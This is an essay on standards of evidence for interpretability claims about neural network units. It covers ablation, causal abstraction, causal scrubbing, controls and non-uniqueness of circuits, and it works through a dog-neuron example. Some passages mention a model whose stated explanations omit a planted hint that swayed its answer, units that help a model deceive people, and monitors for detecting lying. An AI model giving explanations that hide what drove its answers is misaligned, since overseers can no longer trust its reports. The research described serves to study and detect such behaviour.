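Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how blood circulates, but to make a noise if we want to explain how doctors diagnose heart disease with a stethoscope. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan tied function to history instead. On their accounts, roughly, the heart's function is to pump because pumping is why animals have hearts, and the noise is a side effect. A historical account also makes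 sense of failure, since a stopped heart still has the function of pumping.

Training a neural network resembles natural selection because it favours weights that reduce error. Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise dogs, and a wildlife park later uses the same network to count wolves. A unit that responds to pointed ears now helps to find wolves, so on Cummins's account, helping to find wolves is one of its functions. On a historical account, its function is still to help recognise dogs.

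Ablation and steering show what a unit contributes now, which is evidence of function in Cummins's sense. A historical claim about function also needs evidence from training. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that this history can be complicated because language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as part of that history.

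*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a harder case called Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no history, so a purely historical account implies that its heart has no function even though it pumps blood. Such an account would also imply that units have no function in a network whose weights came out right by luck. What a unit does now seems more important than its history for predicting or controlling a network. A unit that helps a model to deceive people is a risk whether or not training favoured it for that reason.

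### Information, use and error

Researchers often say that a unit "represents" a property, such as being a dog. Harding proposes three conditions for such a claim. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

The third condition addresses what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a "dog neuron" fires on a wolf, we could say that it has made a mistake, or that it represents "dog or wolf" and is right. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so we can't choose between them from information alone. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about people wearing prisms that shift what they see to one side. At first they reach for objects in the wrong place, but their visual systems carry as much information about the objects as anyone else's.

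For Harding, a representation is wrong if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks, which usually makes the output worse. In one of Harding's imagined examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could test this by changing the activations to mark the word as a noun and checking whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

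A probe that works on new inputs meets Harding's condition on information. To test for use, a researcher must remove the information about one property, leave everything else in the activations alone, and check that the network performs its task worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding proposes making the property harder to read for every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble those layers. Which probes are plausible is still an open question.

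Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets similar conditions but doesn't require that the representation help the system succeed. Someone who always misreads a map in the same way gets lost reliably, but is still using the map. Yetman also points out that using a map to soak up spilled milk is not using it as a map. Likewise, ablating a unit can do damage for reasons unrelated to the property the unit is named after.

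### Predictions that could fail

The simplest standard is that a claim about what a unit does should be falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to improve a vague claim in stages. The claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function is too vague to refute. The claim that selective neurons exist is testable, but finding some means little, since a few would exist by chance. A better claim is that ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy.

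The strongest ablation tests also include predictions of where the damage will occur and how large it will be. Ablating a neuron that is selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and ablating a more selective neuron should lower it more. These tests also include the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions that combine several neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage than removing any one neuron.

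In the small dog network, the results would support the rival hypothesis, because only removing the direction h1 + h3 lowers the score. They would not show that h1 is enough on its own. Leavitt and Morcos write that their two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, but both are ablations, so they test only necessity.

### Predicting the results of interventions

Causal abstraction tests more detailed predictions. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be using and matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. If the researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the network, both should give the same answer.

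*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four inputs, grouped into two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. For example, the answer is "yes" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for C, D, E, F, where neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

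Now the researcher runs the network on A, A, B, B, but gives the units matched to the first pair the activations they had on C, D, E, F. If the network uses this algorithm, it should treat the first pair as different and the second as the same, and answer no. Neither input gives that answer on its own, which makes this a good test. The researcher repeats it with many inputs and calculates

interchange accuracy = interventions that give the predicted answer / all interventions

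Causal scrubbing, a related method from 2022, tests whether the details that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis really are. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the network still performs as well. Suppose we hypothesize that h1 doesn't matter in the dog network. We can then replace its activation with its activation on a random photo. On a dog photo this changes nothing, because h3 keeps the score at 1. On a photo without a dog, the replacement sometimes comes from a dog photo, and the score wrongly rises from 0 to 1. This shows that the hypothesis is false, which setting h1 alone to 0 would never have shown.

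Scrubbing can't reject a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters, because then no two inputs are equivalent and there is nothing to replace. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for a hypothesis that allows many replacements.

### When the test is too easy to pass

Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The simplest maps match each variable to particular neurons. A linear map can also match variables to directions in activation space, and a nonlinear map can itself be a neural network. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that gives the right answers fits every network that gives the right answers.

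If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map between the activations and an algorithm's variables can identify the input, calculate the variables itself and store them. When a researcher changes one of those variables, the map can produce activations that make the network give the required answer. A perfect score may then reflect the map more than the network.

This also happened in practice. On the task with four inputs, where guessing is right about half the time, a nonlinear map reached more than 80% on networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. The researchers tested the maps on examples they hadn't used for fitting, so memorisation can't explain the scores.

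Linear maps were much better evidence. On the task with names, they scored close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore helps, but it requires assuming that the network stores information in directions, and a researcher may not know whether that is true.

If the researcher chooses a single neuron in advance, a claim about it avoids most of this problem, because the neuron's own activation has to represent the variable. Searching thousands of neurons for the best match brings back some of the flexibility.

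### Controls for the thing claimed

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, distinguishes four claims that researchers often run together. A variable is *present* if someone can read it from the activations. It is *attributed* to certain components if they account for most of its effect, and a site is *perturbable* if changing the activations there changes the output. The variable is *causally used* only if the output depends on its particular value. To show this, the effect of an intervention has to be clearly larger than the effect of a control that lacks the variable but is otherwise as similar as possible:

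specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

Eftekharizadeh applied this to the explanations that language models give for their answers. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert, so Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanations used the expert's choice at all.

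One test copied activations from the stage where the model answers into the stage where it explains. This changed a measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a prompt where the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had named.

Another test used a direction that predicted the expert's choice very well. In one model, changing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction with similar statistics, and many researchers would have run no further controls. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

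This control may be too strict, because the scrambled direction is still built from real differences between prompts with different expert choices. That direction could have an effect because the model uses those differences. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests have not established causal use, which is the right conclusion from a failed control.

A control can also be a whole model. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied models that reason in hidden states instead of written steps. In one model, Coconut, the probability of the correct path through a graph rises with each hidden step, which earlier researchers took as a sign that the model was searching through several paths. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without the feedback loop that was supposed to perform the search. Removing all the hidden steps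 lowered Coconut's accuracy on these problems only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, the removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the hidden steps matter for some tasks.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Even a well-controlled effect supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state these assumptions, as economists do. In causal inference, an effect is *identified* if the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Someone who uses patching to argue that a few attention heads are responsible for a behaviour assumes, among other things, that patching doesn't activate a route the model doesn't normally use. The researchers who traced how GPT-2 handles the sentence about Mary and John did not state this assumption,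 and Makelov and colleagues later showed that it can fail.

Under the proposed rules, a paper should make clear whether its claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. It should list the main assumptions and, for each one, give a test or possible result that would count against it and explain what would change if it were false. For a claim that the output depends on a dog neuron, the list might include the assumption that the replacement value doesn't disturb later layers in unusual ways. Lin and Liu concede that such lists could become a formality.

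Their evidence that researchers neglect these assumptions is weaker than it looks. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could not have seen such a section. An audit that included the main text also found none, but it covered only ten deliberately chosen papers. Joshi and colleagues looked at 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which may or may not be meant causally.

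Joshi and colleagues distinguish claims from observation, claims about the average effect of an intervention, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The third kind is hard to check in medicine, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. It is easier to check in a network with no randomness, because a researcher can run the network on the same photo again with one unit changed. The researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed, as the experiments with LayerNorm showed.

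To establish a unit's causal role as well as its causal relevance, Hu and colleagues want researchers to predict when its effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same. They also want researchers to be open to revising their choice of unit. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists can still read information about a task from a population of cells after leaving out the individually selective ones. Different models can also carry out the same algorithm with different components, in which case individual components are probably the wrong level for a general explanation.

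### More than one explanation can pass

An explanation could meet all these standards and still not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations in terms of simple logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000.

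One neuron can have two interpretations that both fit every activation. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron computes OR if we count an activation of at least 1 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. The same effect may reduce the number in large models, which have to use their units for many purposes, but nobody can run such an exhaustive search on them to check.

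Some of these explanations are compatible. In the dog network, six of the eight possible sets of h1, h2 and h3 include at least one dog detector, so each of the six is enough to produce the right score. These explanations conflict only if someone calls one set *the* mechanism. The different logical interpretations of the same neurons are a more serious problem, because they are different accounts of what the network computes.

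Non-uniqueness therefore affects claims about how a unit contributes more than claims about what happens when it is ablated. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on dogs, finding another explanation doesn't change that fact. But a rival account of how the unit contributes may predict the same results so far. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Separating rival accounts of a unit may also require a new kind of test. If no possible test could separate them, it may not matter which one we choose.

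### When a rough label is enough

Meeting these standards would waste effort in much everyday research. Someone looking through 10,000 units needs rough labels to decide which ten to study, and those labels do little harm as long as nobody later treats them as findings. Leavitt and Morcos recommend using intuition as a starting point, and Joshi and colleagues accept that methods without guarantees may be enough for exploration.

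Others argue that researchers should judge explanations by their practical use. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Neel Nanda and others to choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on those tasks. Méloux and colleagues also consider this view reasonable. If several explanations help people predict and control a network, it may not matter that they disagree about its inner workings. Similarly, physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

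Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the real one. Probes built on learned features, for instance, can fail when the data changes. They argue that, for safety, we need to know why a method works so we can tell when it will stop working. This is a good objection to relying on a single benchmark, but supporters of the practical view could answer it by testing on more varied data.

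The practical view is most convincing when it matches the claim about a unit to what the claim is for. Someone building a monitor that warns when a model is about to lie needs a unit that encodes lying in the situations where people will use the monitor, whether or not the model uses that unit. Someone who wants to stop the lying by changing the unit needs evidence that the change works and doesn't damage other abilities. Neither needs to know why training produced the unit.

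### Matching claims to evidence

The table combines the proposed standards. X is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog.

| Claim about the unit | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to X in this dataset | Activations across the whole range, with and without X | Activation is no higher with X than without it |
| X itself activates it | New or edited inputs that separate X from what usually accompanies it | Removing only X leaves the activation unchanged |
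| It encodes X | Accurate predictions of X from its activation on new data | The predictions are no better than guessing |
| The output about X depends on it | Ablation with realistic replacement values, compared with similar units | No effect, even with likely backups removed, or the same effect from the similar units |
| It carries X to the output | Interchange interventions between inputs that differ in X, and between inputs that share X | The output doesn't follow X, or changes just as much when X is the same |
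| It plays a particular role in the computation | Interventions for which rival accounts predict different results | The results fit a rival account better |
| It computes X for purpose Y | Evidence of its role, an account of how its inputs produce X, and evidence from training that it exists because it helps with Y | It develops just as often when it can't help with Y |

A later claim can be true of a unit even when an earlier one is false. For example, unit k in the dog network encodes dogs and affects the score without responding to dogs. Each result also holds only for the conditions tested, so an ablation on clear daytime photos shows little about the unit's effect on photos taken at night.

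The images that most strongly activate a hypothetical neuron in an image classifier all show dogs. On 10,000 new photos, 1,000 of which contain dogs, the neuron is active for 900 of the dog photos and 300 of the others, so it clearly responds to dogs in this dataset. When researchers edit the dogs out of the photos, its activation falls almost to 0. Lawns without dogs don't activate it, so it isn't responding to the grass.

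But most of the 300 other photos show wolves and foxes. The neuron's activation predicts "dog" fairly well here because three quarters of the photos that activate it contain dogs. It would be a much worse predictor in a collection full of wolves. A wolf and a dog that produce the same activation also have the same effect through this neuron, since it passes on only one number. "Dog-like animal" therefore describes what activates it better than "dog" does.

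Next, the researchers replace the neuron's activation with its activation on random photos. The classifier's accuracy on dogs falls from 90% to 84%, and most of the new mistakes are dogs classified as cats. Doing the same to each of 20 other neurons that are about as active on dogs lowers accuracy by at most 1 point. The output about dogs therefore depends on this neuron, at least for photos like these.

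Removing the neuron would lead to the same mistakes whether it adds evidence for "dog" or counts against "cat". To find out which it does, the researchers raise its activation on photos of cars. If the neuron promotes "dog", the dog score should rise. If the dog score stays the same and only the cat score falls, then dogs activate the neuron, but its effect is to count against "cat".

Whether the neuron exists *in order to* rule out cats is a further question. The researchers could test this by training several new networks on the same photos without the cats. If neurons that respond to dog-like animals appear just as often, they form for some other reason, and ruling out cats may be only one of the neuron's uses in this network.
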